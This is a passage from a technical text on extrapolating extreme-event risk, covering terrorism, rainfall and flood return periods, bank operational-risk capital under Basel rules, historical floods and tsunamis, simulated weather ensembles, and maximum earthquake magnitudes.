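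Unlike the Venezuelan and stock market analyses, the main estimate for 11 September also uses data from after the event. These data include the 2007 Sinjar bombing and the attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan that account for much of the rise in yearly numbers, from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. About 88% of the attacks in the database date from 1998 or later. At the average risk per attack under the power law, the roughly 1,600 attacks before 1998 had only about a 4% chance of including one as deadly as 11 September.

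Clauset and Woodard also fitted those earlier attacks alone and estimated a 48% chance, with an interval of 31% to 61%. Before 1998 the database covers mainly international attacks, which have a heavier tail, with an alpha of about 0.9. The estimated chance for the same 1,600 attacks is therefore 4% or 48%, depending on whether the tail is fitted with the later, mostly domestic attacks included. An analyst in 2000 would have had only the earlier data and would probably have found a high risk. But an alpha below 1 implies an infinite expected number of deaths, which would have given the analyst reason to distrust the fit.

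Clauset and Woodard put the 2001 attack back into the data and calculated the chance of another attack at least as deadly between 2012 and 2021.

| Tail model | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |

The estimate depends more on the assumed number of attacks than on the tail model. Moving from the lowest number to the highest multiplies the log-normal estimate by 15, while switching from the log-normal to the power law at 2,000 attacks a year multiplies it by 2.4. A decade of data is also too little to distinguish the two models well. At 2,000 attacks a year, the log-normal gives an 81% chance of no such attack in a decade and the power law gives 54%, so a decade without one would favour the log-normal by odds of only 1.5 to 1.

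Whether an event counts as an outlier can depend on how much of the record the analyst fits. *Dragon-kings* describes a test by Janczura and Weron on insured catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004, including Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the destruction of the World Trade Center. None of these three events was an outlier when they fitted a power law to only the larger losses, but the two largest losses were outliers when they fitted it to the whole record.

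### Choosing cases by their outcome

Maiquetía's rainfall was reanalysed in 2003 only because the storm hit that stretch of coast, and this selection changes what the return periods imply. Suppose hydrologists around the world watch 10,000 rain gauges, each with a perfectly accurate model. Events with a return period of 4,280 years would then occur at two or three gauges in an average year, so seeing one at Maiquetía is no evidence against the plug-in model that gave that figure. A 17.6-million-year event would occur somewhere in the network only about once in 1,800 years. The Gumbel fit therefore remains discredited after allowing for selection, but we can't conclude from this case that 130 years is a better estimate than 4,280.

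Hurricane Mitch provides a second example of the Gumbel model failing. In 1998, it sent about 4,000 million cubic metres of water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua, more than double the previous maximum. Sisson and colleagues report that a Gumbel fit to the earlier data gives this event a return period of about 820,000 years. The return period falls to 916 years when the shape parameter is also estimated, and to 311 years after averaging over uncertainty in the parameters. In this case, the earlier data were already evidence against the Gumbel model, since the likelihood test rejects a shape of zero at the 5% level.

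Sisson and colleagues' third site, San Juan in Puerto Rico, had suffered no such disaster. From 35 yearly maxima, the plug-in Gumbel fit puts the hundred-year daily rainfall at 232 mm, and the predictive model with a free shape puts it at 416 mm. The predictive model's thousand-year figure is well over a metre, which they accept may be physically unrealistic. They also admit that their preferred approach is easy to recommend because it generally gives the more cautious estimate, while other people must pay to build to it. If analysts compare methods only at sites where disaster struck, the method with the heavier tail will almost always look better, because its overestimates occur at places like San Juan and take centuries to recognise.

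Hindsight can also affect the choices within an analysis. Coles and Pericchi left the disaster out of their data, but they knew about it when they chose the threshold and decided to separate the seasons. Both choices are well justified, but so is the higher threshold that Süveges and Davison tried, which gives an estimated return period of 30 million years. A forecast recorded in 1998, before the disaster, would have been stronger evidence than either analysis.

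Including the disaster creates an error in the other direction. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, point out that large floods often prompt the studies that estimate flood risk. Suppose that a flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 200, and that an engineer waits for the first one and then divides one flood by the number of years so far. This estimate averages 2.7% over possible histories, more than five times the true 0.5%, because an early flood produces a very high estimate. Barlow and colleagues studied the river Lune in north-west England after its 2015 flood, which had the largest flow ever measured in the United Kingdom. They found that ignoring the reason for the study would lead to flood defences much larger than necessary.

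Belzile and Davison applied a similar correction to Venezuela. They assumed that the study would begin on the first day with more than 282 mm of rain, and calculated the likelihood of the data given that the record had just ended with such a day. They then tested whether the median wettest day in 50 years could be above 410.4 mm. The p-value was 0.095 without the correction and 0.019 with it, so only the corrected analysis rejected this possibility at the 5% level. The correction therefore gives stronger evidence that the storm was unusually large even for a 50-year period.

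### Counting records across many series

A fairer test chooses the series first and then counts every record, including the small ones and the years without any. If the years are exchangeable and there are no ties, year *k* of a series sets a record with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of records in *n* years, counting the first year, is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*.

If the years are exchangeable, the expected number of records is 3.9 in 28 years and only 5.2 in 100 years. Like the rank rule, using this count requires no model of the tail, so it tests only exchangeability.

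A single series gives a weak test. The 28 stock market falls contain two records, in 1960 and 1962. The expected number is 3.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so two is unremarkable. Venice is a more striking example because its yearly highest sea levels clearly rise over time, as Belzile and Davison show with data from 1887 to 2019. Yet the record of 194 cm, set in 1966, stood for the next 53 years. If the years were exchangeable, the highest of the first 80 would have had a 60% chance of standing that long, so anyone who looked only at records would have missed the trend.

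Selection makes the test unreliable for the California earthquake series. The last eight years of the series, from 1987 to 1994, contain three records, when the expected number is 0.4. If the years were exchangeable, the chance of at least three would be about 0.6%. That figure greatly overstates the evidence against exchangeability, because the series is famous for how it ended and the eight-year window starts at a record. The growing share of insured homes is one possible reason the years might not be exchangeable.

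The count of records becomes informative when there are many series. If 1,000 independent series each have 50 earlier years, about 20 should set a record in the next year, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a count of 40 would be very hard to attribute to chance. But weather stations are not independent, because one heatwave can break records across a continent. If 1,000 stations formed 20 groups of 50 that always set records together, the expected count would still be about 20, but the standard deviation would be 31. The analyst could then conclude nothing from a single year and would have to combine many years or widely separated regions.

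Heat over land clearly fails the test, given the excess of records that Van Velthoven and colleagues point out. The 1/(*n* + 1) rule therefore underestimates the probability of record heat several-fold, as does any model that treats past and present years alike. This result doesn't apply to floods or insured losses, which have their own trends and need separate counts of records.

Steady growth can have a large effect on loss records. Suppose that each year's largest loss follows the extreme value distribution with an alpha of 1.5, and that all losses grow by a fixed percentage each year. The chance that year *n* sets a record is then

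(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*^*n*),

where *r* is the yearly growth factor raised to the power −1.5. Without growth, the hundredth year has a 1% chance. With growth of 1% a year the chance is 1.9%, and with 3% it is 4.4%. Inflation and new building could easily produce growth of that size, so an insurer that counts records in unadjusted money will find too many of them even if the underlying hazard has not changed.

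The count ignores the sizes of records, so it can't be used to choose between the Gumbel fit for Venezuela and its rivals, which predict records of different sizes. Testing those predictions requires comparing the size of each new record with the old one, again across series chosen in advance. If 100 insurers each had the 99 losses of the made-up example and then a record loss, about 35 of the new losses would be more than double the old maximum. With an exponential tail and an average excess of 5 million, only one or two would be. So 100 records could easily distinguish the two tails, even if none was large enough to attract a study of its own.

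## Bank capital for losses expected once in a thousand years

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, built this kind of extrapolation into its Basel II rules. Banks had to hold capital against operational losses, such as those from fraud, errors, lawsuits and fines. These losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, write that the term "operational risk" became popular after 1995, when one trader's hidden bets bankrupted Barings bank.

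A bank could calculate its operational risk capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the result had to be comparable to the 99.9% quantile of a year's losses, the total that a bank exceeds on average once in 1,000 years. The bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted such a model. It could choose any distribution if it could show that its approach captured severe losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) puts the operational risk capital of major Australian banks in 2012 at AUD 1.8 to 2.5 billion, or 8% to 10% of their total capital.

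### From a list of losses to a capital figure

The most widely used model, the loss distribution approach, has two parts. A frequency model gives the probability of each number of losses in a year, and a severity model gives the probability of each loss size. *Functional Correlation Approach to Operational Risk in Banking Organizations* lists the Poisson distribution as a common choice for frequency and the lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions as popular choices for severity. A computer simulates a year by drawing a number of losses and a size for each, then adding up the sizes. If it simulates a million years, the capital figure is the annual total that only 1,000 of them exceed. The simulation estimates the fitted model's 99.9% quantile precisely, but it adds no information about real losses.

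If the severity tail is heavy, an enormous annual total usually results from one enormous loss rather than several large ones. The chance that the total exceeds a very large size *x* is therefore close to the expected number of losses per year multiplied by the chance that a single loss exceeds *x*. Setting this product equal to 0.001 and solving for *x* gives the single-loss approximation.

Suppose a bank recorded the 99 losses of the made-up example over five years, or about 20 a year. The approximation then requires the size that one loss in 20,000 exceeds. With the true tail, this is 20,000^(2/3), or about 737 million, 34 times the largest loss on record. Adding the expected total of the year's other losses, about 60 million, would make the figure more accurate, but the calculations below omit it.

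The frequency model matters much less than the tail. Doubling the number of losses per year raises the figure to 1.2 billion, while lowering alpha from 1.5 to 1.2 raises it to 3.8 billion.

### How much data the standard needs

A bank with 20 losses a year would wait 1,000 years on average for one loss above 737 million. Counting ten such losses would take about 10,000 years, and the resulting estimate would still have a standard error of about 30%. A fitted power law needs less data because it also uses smaller losses. But if the bank fits only the largest tenth of its losses, it needs about 2,600 of these large losses, or nearly 1,300 years of records, to reduce the standard error of the capital figure to 10%. This assumes that the power law is exactly right.

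Cope, Mignola and colleagues, in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. A talk, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, calls many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggests changing the regulations instead. In *Uphill struggle*, Mignola argues that measuring risk to this standard is impossible. The Basel Committee conceded part of this in the rules, which warn that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable for business lines with heavy tails and few losses.

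A bank also cannot check the model by waiting. The probability of a decade in which no year's losses exceed the capital figure is 99% if the true chance of exceeding it is 0.1% a year, and still 93% if the true chance is seven times higher. Combining data from many banks gives more evidence, but their losses are not independent, because an investigation into a common practice can lead to fines at several banks at once.

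### One more loss, or a different curve

The table shows how much the capital figure for the same bank depends on the analyst's choices and on one additional loss.

| Tail used | Capital figure (millions) |
|---|---|
| True tail | 737 |
| Power law fitted to the ten largest losses, plug-in | 393 |
| The same fit after one more loss, of 100 million | 2,450 |
| Power law fitted to the ten largest losses, predictive | 3,700 |
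| Lognormal tail that matches the true tail at two points | 215 |

A single loss of 100 million adds about 2 billion to the plug-in figure, because it raises the estimated shape from 0.59 to 0.82. About one in ten five-year records from this distribution contains a loss at least that large, so two banks with identical risks could easily have very different requirements.

Averaged over many such records, the bank's losses would exceed the plug-in figure about once in 140 years instead of once in 1,000. The predictive figure corrects this on average, but for this record it is about five times the capital needed under the true tail. The plug-in figure is lower, so a bank that wants to hold less capital has a reason to prefer it.

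The lognormal tail in the last row gives the same loss sizes as the true tail at exceedance probabilities of 10% and 1%, and sizes that differ by at most about 8% between those points. A bank with about ten losses in this range could not tell the two curves apart, yet the capital calculated from one is more than three times the capital calculated from the other.

The capital figure would remain uncertain even if the bank chose the right family of distributions. One of the banks simulated by Peters and colleagues has ten potentially very large losses a year, which follow a lognormal distribution. The study uses two values for the standard deviation of the logarithms, 2.5 and 2.8. By the single-loss approximation, moving from the lower value to the higher one triples the medium-sized bank's capital figure, from about €1.8 billion to €5.4 billion. With five years of these losses, the standard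 error of that parameter is 0.25, so the data could barely distinguish the two values. The simulated bank also has 990 smaller losses a year, and a real bank would have to work out which of its losses belong to which group.

### Fitted tails with an infinite mean

Some fitted severity distributions had an alpha below 1, and therefore an infinite expected loss. Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues report such a result in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses* and describe it as consistent with other studies. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin drew attention to the consequences of such models, especially for diversification, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006).

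The 99.9% quantile still exists when the mean is infinite, but it can be absurdly large. With 20 losses a year, a minimum loss of 1 million and an alpha of 0.8, the capital figure is about 238 billion. If the amounts are in Australian dollars, that is roughly ten times the total capital of a major Australian bank in 2012. If one business line has an infinite mean loss, the whole bank's expected loss is infinite too. The Basel rules let a bank subtract its expected loss from the capital figure if it had already allowed for that loss elsewhere, but subtracting an infinite expected loss is meaningless.

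Diversification can also increase risk. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn write the basic capital calculation as a sum of separate 99.9% quantiles for 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event. This sum can be too low when losses have an infinite mean, even though the worst years of different cells rarely coincide. For two identical, independent cells with an alpha of 1.5, the quantile of the combined loss is about 1.6 times that of one cell, so adding the two quantiles is cautious. With an alpha of 0.8, it is about 2.4 times, so the sum is too low. For 56 such cells, the true quantile is about 2.7 times the sum. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove that for a broad class of infinite-mean losses, spreading a position over several of them makes it riskier by any risk measure that rises when losses get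 larger.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) argues that such models are particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks, and that infinite means arise easily. For example, if a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its reciprocal has an infinite mean. An infinite mean therefore doesn't show that a model is wrong. A bank can't lose an infinite amount. Adding an upper limit on losses makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the limit.

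But an estimate of alpha below 1 from only a few losses is weak evidence that the true alpha is below 1. If the true alpha is 1.5, about 7% of power-law fits to the ten largest losses give an estimate below 1. A bank that made such a fit in each of 56 independent cells would have about a 98% chance of estimating an infinite mean for at least one cell, even though the true mean was finite in all of them.

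### Borrowed losses and imagined ones

The Basel rules required banks to supplement their own data with losses from other banks and with expert judgement about severe events. Pooling can greatly reduce sampling error. If 100 banks each contribute 20 losses a year for five years, the largest tenth of the pool contains about 1,000 losses, and the standard error of the capital figure falls to about 16%. But the expected number of losses above 737 million in the pool is only one half.

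This precision depends on the banks having the same severity tail, perhaps after an adjustment for size. Peters and colleagues doubt this, because banks differ in business, size and the countries they work in. Suppose the pooled alpha is 1.5 but two member banks have alphas of 1.3 and 1.7. Their correct capital figures are about 2 billion and 340 million, but the pooled estimate gives both 737 million. Adding members would make the pooled estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both banks.

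The pool also exaggerates the share of large losses if banks report them more reliably than small ones. Giacometti and colleagues proposed a correction for this bias, and Buch-Kromann adapted her kernel estimator to data with unreported losses.

Scenario analysis asks managers and risk specialists to describe plausible severe losses and judge how often they would occur. The Basel Committee expected it to play a larger role where there was too little loss data. A scenario can prevent the worst errors that come from fitting a distribution to a few losses. In the example, a loss above 100 million happens about once in 50 years. If alpha is 1.5, an expert who knows this frequency gets the correct capital figure, and one who says once in 25 years still gets only 1.2 billion.

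But a scenario fixes only one point on the tail, and the capital figure lies well beyond it. With the same scenario and an alpha of 1, the capital figure is 2 billion. The bank therefore needs either a second, rarer scenario, which is harder to judge, or an alpha estimated from the data that were already too sparse. The Committee also required banks to check scenarios against actual losses over time, but a once-in-50-years judgement takes centuries to check. As with the expert ratings in the computer security model, agreement among the experts doesn't show that their frequencies are right.

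A bank can also add a hypothetical very large loss to the fitted distribution. Adding a loss of 10 billion with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 raises the 99.9% quantile by only about 7%, and a loss of 100 billion with the same chance would raise it by the same amount. The capital standard therefore gives a bank little reason to consider how large its rarest losses could be. The average loss beyond the quantile rises by about 40% when the 10 billion loss is added. The size and frequency of the added loss are assumptions that nothing in the record supports.

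### Replacing the models with a formula

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to remove internal models for operational risk. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks hard to compare and weakened confidence in reported capital ratios. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), which confirmed the decision, adds that capital had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that the sources of such losses, including fines for misconduct, are hard to predict with internal models. For internal models in general, it notes that banks have an incentive to minimise the risk they report.

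The current formula, in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, starts with a measure of a bank's income called the business indicator. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of it by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The total is the business indicator component, BIC. The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. Capital is the BIC multiplied by

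ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The multiplier is 1 when the two components are equal.

A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €270 million. If its losses average €18 million a year, its LC is also €270 million, and so is its capital. An extra loss of €180 million doubles the LC but raises capital by only 24%, to about €335 million. An extra loss of €1.8 billion would raise capital to about €580 million, less than a third of that loss. Capital set by this formula is much steadier than capital calculated from a fitted tail, but the formula does not estimate how large the bank's next record loss could be.

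Defenders of internal models objected that the formula proposed in 2016 was itself unstable. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for three banks whose income and true risk never changed, and found that a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next. The proposed formula gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and still more to those above €100 million, which had a total weight of 19. The final version gives every loss a weight of 15, so these results don't apply to it directly.

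They also argued that the formula discards useful information, such as scenarios and other banks' losses. Internal models were supposed to reward banks for investing in better controls by lowering their required capital as their risk fell. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope also found, in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal*, that the formula did not respond appropriately to changes in a bank's risk. All three had also worked on the study of whether banks could measure the 99.9% quantile. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the models and standardise how banks build them. This would make banks easier to compare but would not give them more large losses to fit the models to.

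The contrast between the two approaches is weaker because extrapolation had already influenced the formula's design before the Committee proposed to stop banks from extrapolating themselves. Peters and colleagues explain that the formula developed from an earlier proposal. For that proposal, the Committee fitted four severity distributions to data from many banks, used the single-loss approximation to estimate each bank's 99.9% quantile, and then related these estimates to figures in the banks' accounts.

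### The rules in 2026

Countries may set the multiplier to 1 for all their banks, so that past losses don't affect the minimum requirement. Several have done so, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that specialises in operational risk.

| Jurisdiction | Start of the new rule | Past losses affect the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
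| Canada | February 2023 | Yes, for larger banks |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

The British regulator's reasons, as ORX summarises them, come closest to the statistical objection. The regulator says that the loss distribution is unusually fat-tailed, that data are scarce, and that rare, severe events are too varied to predict one another well. It also expects past losses to become less relevant as a bank's business changes. For banks with large past losses, it prefers to assess extra capital case by case.

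In early December 2026, the existing US rule still used internal models for the largest banks. FedFin's *Operational Risk-Based Capital Standards* explains that the rule covers only categories I and II, the top two of the four groups into which regulators sort large banks. A 2023 proposal would have replaced the models with a standard formula for all four groups, but regulators withdrew it in March 2026 and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Clancy (2026), in *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*, reports that banks in categories III and IV could opt out of the new regime. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank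 capital rules by end of year*. The proposal set no compliance deadline, which Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, expected to make it harder for risk teams to get the resources to prepare.

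## Evidence from outside the loss record

Floods and tsunamis leave layers of sand and marks on buildings, and weather and earthquakes obey physical laws. Engineers and insurers can use these traces and laws to estimate the probability of events larger than any in the measured record. Fraud, by contrast, leaves few traces outside a bank's own books.

### Floods older than the gauge

In July 2021 a flood on the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, killed 134 people in the river's valley. *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the yearbook *Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler*, gives the previous record at the Altenahr gauge as 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016. The official hundred-year flow was 241 cubic metres per second. The 2021 flood destroyed the gauge before the water peaked, but flood marks suggest a peak of 1,000 to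 1,200, more than four times the old record.

In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the Ahr's yearly peak flows from 1946 to 2019. The curve matched those 74 peaks very well. They then added five floods from 1804 to 1920, whose flows other researchers had reconstructed from high-water marks and old cross-sections of the river. The July 1804 flood reached about 1,090 cubic metres per second (range 850 to 1,440), and Vorogushyn and colleagues assume the same peak flow for 2021. The June 1910 flood reached about 500.

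| | Gauge record only | With the older floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hundred-year flow (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269–365) |
| Thousand-year flow (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465–795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645–58,731) |

The older floods raise the estimated shape parameter from 0.06 to 0.26, and this increase accounts for most of the change. Nobody measured the ordinary floods before 1946, so Vorogushyn and colleagues filled the missing years by drawing at random from the smaller measured ones. This assumes that ordinary floods have not changed since 1804. They also started the extended series some years before 1804, because a series that begins with its largest flood makes such floods look more common than they are.

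Even a return period of 8,663 years looks too long. If it were right, the chance of another flood as large as the 1804 one occurring by 2021 would have been only 2.5%. Vorogushyn and colleagues explain that the many small floods largely determine the fitted curve, and that the largest floods may have different causes. Most of the yearly peaks at Altenahr came in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. The Venezuelan rainfall record may have contained a similar mixture of events with different causes. The few old floods on record are enough to show that the curve fitted to gauge data alone is wrong, but not enough to determine the tail of a separate distribution for summer floods.

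Old floods can help show which areas are at risk even without an estimate of their return period. The official map of an extreme flood showed little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 victims of the 2021 flood lived. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the 1804 flood on today's terrain, it covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood. Debris that blocked bridges in 2021 explains part of the difference. The researchers recommend showing the largest reliably documented flood on hazard maps.

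Sediment extends the record further back. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* identifies layers from 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood in about the sixth century. A press release on idw, a German science news service, dates that flood to the end of the fifth century. Three of the four floods occurred in the last 218 years, although four floods in roughly 1,500 years would imply a return period of nearly 400 years. Either large floods have become more frequent or the river has washed away some of the older layers, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

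### Sand from the Jogan tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-east Japan, sent a tsunami across the Sendai plain. A chronicle describes a similar disaster in 869, known as the Jogan tsunami. Before 2011, geologists had found sand from the Jogan tsunami kilometres inland, and beneath it sand from two older tsunamis. The deposits therefore recorded three tsunamis in about 3,000 years.

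Three tsunamis of a given size on a coast in 3,000 years give an estimated return period of 1,000 years. If the tsunamis occur at random, the 95% interval runs from about 340 to 4,850 years. Modern earthquake catalogues are much shorter. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009), for instance, analyses Japanese earthquakes from 1923 to 2007. If a coast has no such tsunami in those 85 years, the 95% bound from rank alone rules out only return periods shorter than about 28 years.

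That interval is wide, but it would have changed the assessment of the danger. If the return period is 1,000 years, the chance of seeing no such tsunami in 85 years is 92%, so 85 quiet years are no evidence of safety. The chance of one within 50 years is about 5%, which is high for a power station or a hospital.

Tsunami sand gives only a minimum for the flooded area, because the water usually travels further inland than the sand it drops. Farming and erosion can destroy a sand layer, and a storm can leave one that looks similar. The size of the earthquake is even harder to determine, because different combinations of fault length and slip can flood the same area.

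### Weather that could have happened

For weather, simulations can partly make up for the short historical record. Forecasting centres test their seasonal forecasting systems by rerunning them for past years, many times for each start date, with slightly different initial conditions. After a few weeks the simulated weather no longer follows the real weather, so each run produces a season that could have occurred but did not. The UNSEEN method ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles") treats these runs as extra observations. UNSEEN-open's *What is UNSEEN?*, written by developers of software for the method, traces it to work by Thompson and colleagues in 2017.

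An analyst discards the early weeks of each run, when the runs still resemble the real weather and one another, and pools the rest. With 25 runs for each start date and four usable start dates for the same season, each real year contributes 100 simulated seasons. Kelder, Müller and colleagues (2020) pooled runs this way to enlarge a 35-year record a hundredfold.

The analyst then has to check that runs in the pool from the same start date are no more alike than runs from different years, since near-copies add no information. The distribution of extremes should also stay the same as the runs get longer, because a change would suggest that the model is drifting towards its own climate. To compare the model with reality, the analyst draws thousands of samples from the pool, each as long as the real record, and calculates each sample's average, spread and skewness. The model passes if the real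 record's values all lie within the middle 95% of the simulated ones. If only the average is wrong, the analyst may rescale the simulations.

Thompson and colleagues estimated a 7% chance that, in any given winter, at least one month would break the rainfall record for south-east England. They estimated this tail mass from simulated winters, some of which broke the record. Kelder and colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution that could change over time. They found that three-day rainfall with a return period of 100 years in 1981 on the Arctic islands of Svalbard had a return period of about 40 years by 2015.

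A 35-year record has only about a 30% chance of containing a hundred-year event, whereas 3,500 simulated seasons contain about 35 of them. This reduces the sampling error of the estimated frequency to about 17%, but an error in the model's physics affects all 3,500 seasons. Suppose the model produces hundred-year rainfall half as often as it really occurs. Over 35 years, an average of 0.35 such events would occur in reality and 0.175 in the model, a difference too small for 35 years of measurements to reveal. Checks against measurements are therefore strongest for ordinary seasons and weakest in the unobserved range. The simulations also have a maximum, so estimating the probability of anything larger again requires a fitted tail.

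Suitters, Screen and colleagues (2026) use the method to judge whether the current climate could produce heatwaves like the unprecedented ones in East Antarctica in March 2022 and July–August 2024, or even more extreme ones. Benito Lazaro, Aerts and colleagues (2025) apply it to storm surges in *Using seasonal forecast ensembles to estimate of low-probability high-impact events*. In *Storylines of unprecedented flood risk using reforecast ensemble pooling*, Bianco, Manzato and colleagues (2025) search the simulations for damaging floods in two river basins. The worst simulated floods generally came from more intense versions of the weather patterns that caused past floods. This suggests that the main danger in those basins is a larger version of a familiar event, unless there is a rare weather pattern that the model can't produce.

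### The largest possible earthquake

Physics can also rule out some events. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter law, but they release about 32 times as much energy. If the law held at all magnitudes, the expected energy of an earthquake would be infinite. Seismologists therefore often assume a maximum possible magnitude for each region, which engineers and insurers want to know.

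A common practice is to add between 0.25 and 1 unit to the largest magnitude on record, which Kijko and Singh (2011), in *Statistical Tools for Maximum Possible Earthquake Magnitude Estimation*, call "essentially just a guess". They compare 12 statistical procedures that use the catalogue instead. Several of them solve the equation

*m_max* = *m_obs* + the integral of *F*(*m*)^*n* from *m_min* to *m_max*.

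Here *m_obs* is the largest of the *n* recorded magnitudes, *m_min* is the smallest magnitude the catalogue covers completely, and *F*(*m*) is the probability that one earthquake is no larger than *m*. The integral is the average gap between the true limit and the largest of *n* earthquakes, and the equation adds this gap to the observed maximum. Because *m_max* appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess for *m_max* and substitutes repeatedly until the value stops changing.

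One version estimates *F* with Gaussian kernels, cuts off the smoothed curve at *m_max* and rescales it so that no probability lies above the limit. OpenQuake, a program for calculating earthquake hazard, includes this version with a bandwidth formula based on Silverman's.

For the area around Cape Town, ten of the 12 procedures give a maximum magnitude between 6.75 and 6.89, including the kernel version at 6.82. The other two give 7.26 and 7.74. An earthquake at the highest estimate would release about 30 times as much energy as one at the lowest. Kijko had earlier applied three procedures to southern California and obtained 8.31, 8.32 and 8.34, each with a standard error of more than 0.4.

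Close agreement between such estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all start from the same observed maximum and most add only a small correction. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) provides an example from the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, where gas extraction causes earthquakes. Four estimates of the maximum magnitude lie between 3.70 and 3.78, with the kernel version highest, but the 90% upper bounds from different methods range from 3.98 to 4.50.

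The 99-loss example can test these methods because its true distribution is known to have no maximum, and the logarithms of its losses follow the same exponential law as magnitudes. Kijko and Singh's procedure based on ranked observations gives a largest possible loss of about 27 million, but about one loss in 140 from the true distribution exceeds that amount. The kernel version, with Silverman's bandwidth, has no finite solution, and each substitution raises the estimate further. The lack of a finite limit is correct, but it results from the spacing of the losses in this sample. The equation has a solution only if, on average, the largest of 99 new draws from the uncut smoothed curve would exceed the recorded maximum, and here the top loss is too far above the others for that. If the two largest losses had been closer together, the same method could have given a finite limit.

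### Why a catalogue can't determine the limit

Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, prove that a better estimator would not remove the difficulty. They assume that earthquakes are independent and follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, with a known slope, up to a sharp limit. To compare two possible limits, they calculate the ratio of the catalogue's probabilities under each. No test can extract more information from the catalogue than this ratio contains. Any earthquake larger than the lower limit rules that limit out. If there is none, the ratio depends only on the number of earthquakes, not on their magnitudes.

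Their best case is Japan, with 180 recorded earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between 684 and 2012. If magnitudes had no limit, about 1.4% of earthquakes above 7 would exceed 9. The chance that none of the 180 exceeded 9 would then be about 7%, which is too high to reject an unlimited magnitude at the usual 5% level. A confidence interval for the maximum magnitude therefore has no finite upper end if its confidence level is above about 93%, even though everyone agrees that an unlimited earthquake is impossible.

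Much more data would help, but it takes too long to collect. A catalogue needs about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit of a proposed limit to keep the risk of wrongly accepting too low a limit below 1 in 10,000, with a 5% risk of the opposite error. Holschneider and colleagues compared the lowest and highest limits that experts had considered for eight zones in and around north-western Switzerland, a region with four nuclear power plants. Telling those limits apart with a 5% risk of each error would take about 500 to 3,700 years of records. Replacing the sharp limit with a gradual decline does not help, because the size at which the decline begins is just as hard to determine.

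Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, estimate the largest earthquake in a stated number of future years, which is easier than estimating the largest possible one. Applied to the 180 Japanese earthquakes, with the slope treated as known, their formula gives a 5% chance of an earthquake above about magnitude 9.3 in the next 50 years. The true figure may be higher, because the early centuries of the catalogue probably lack many earthquakes. Over 50,000 years, the magnitude with a 5% chance of being exceeded rises to 12.6, which no fault on Earth could produce. An engineer therefore needs an estimate of the largest possible magnitude for a nuclear waste store, but not for a building with a short life.

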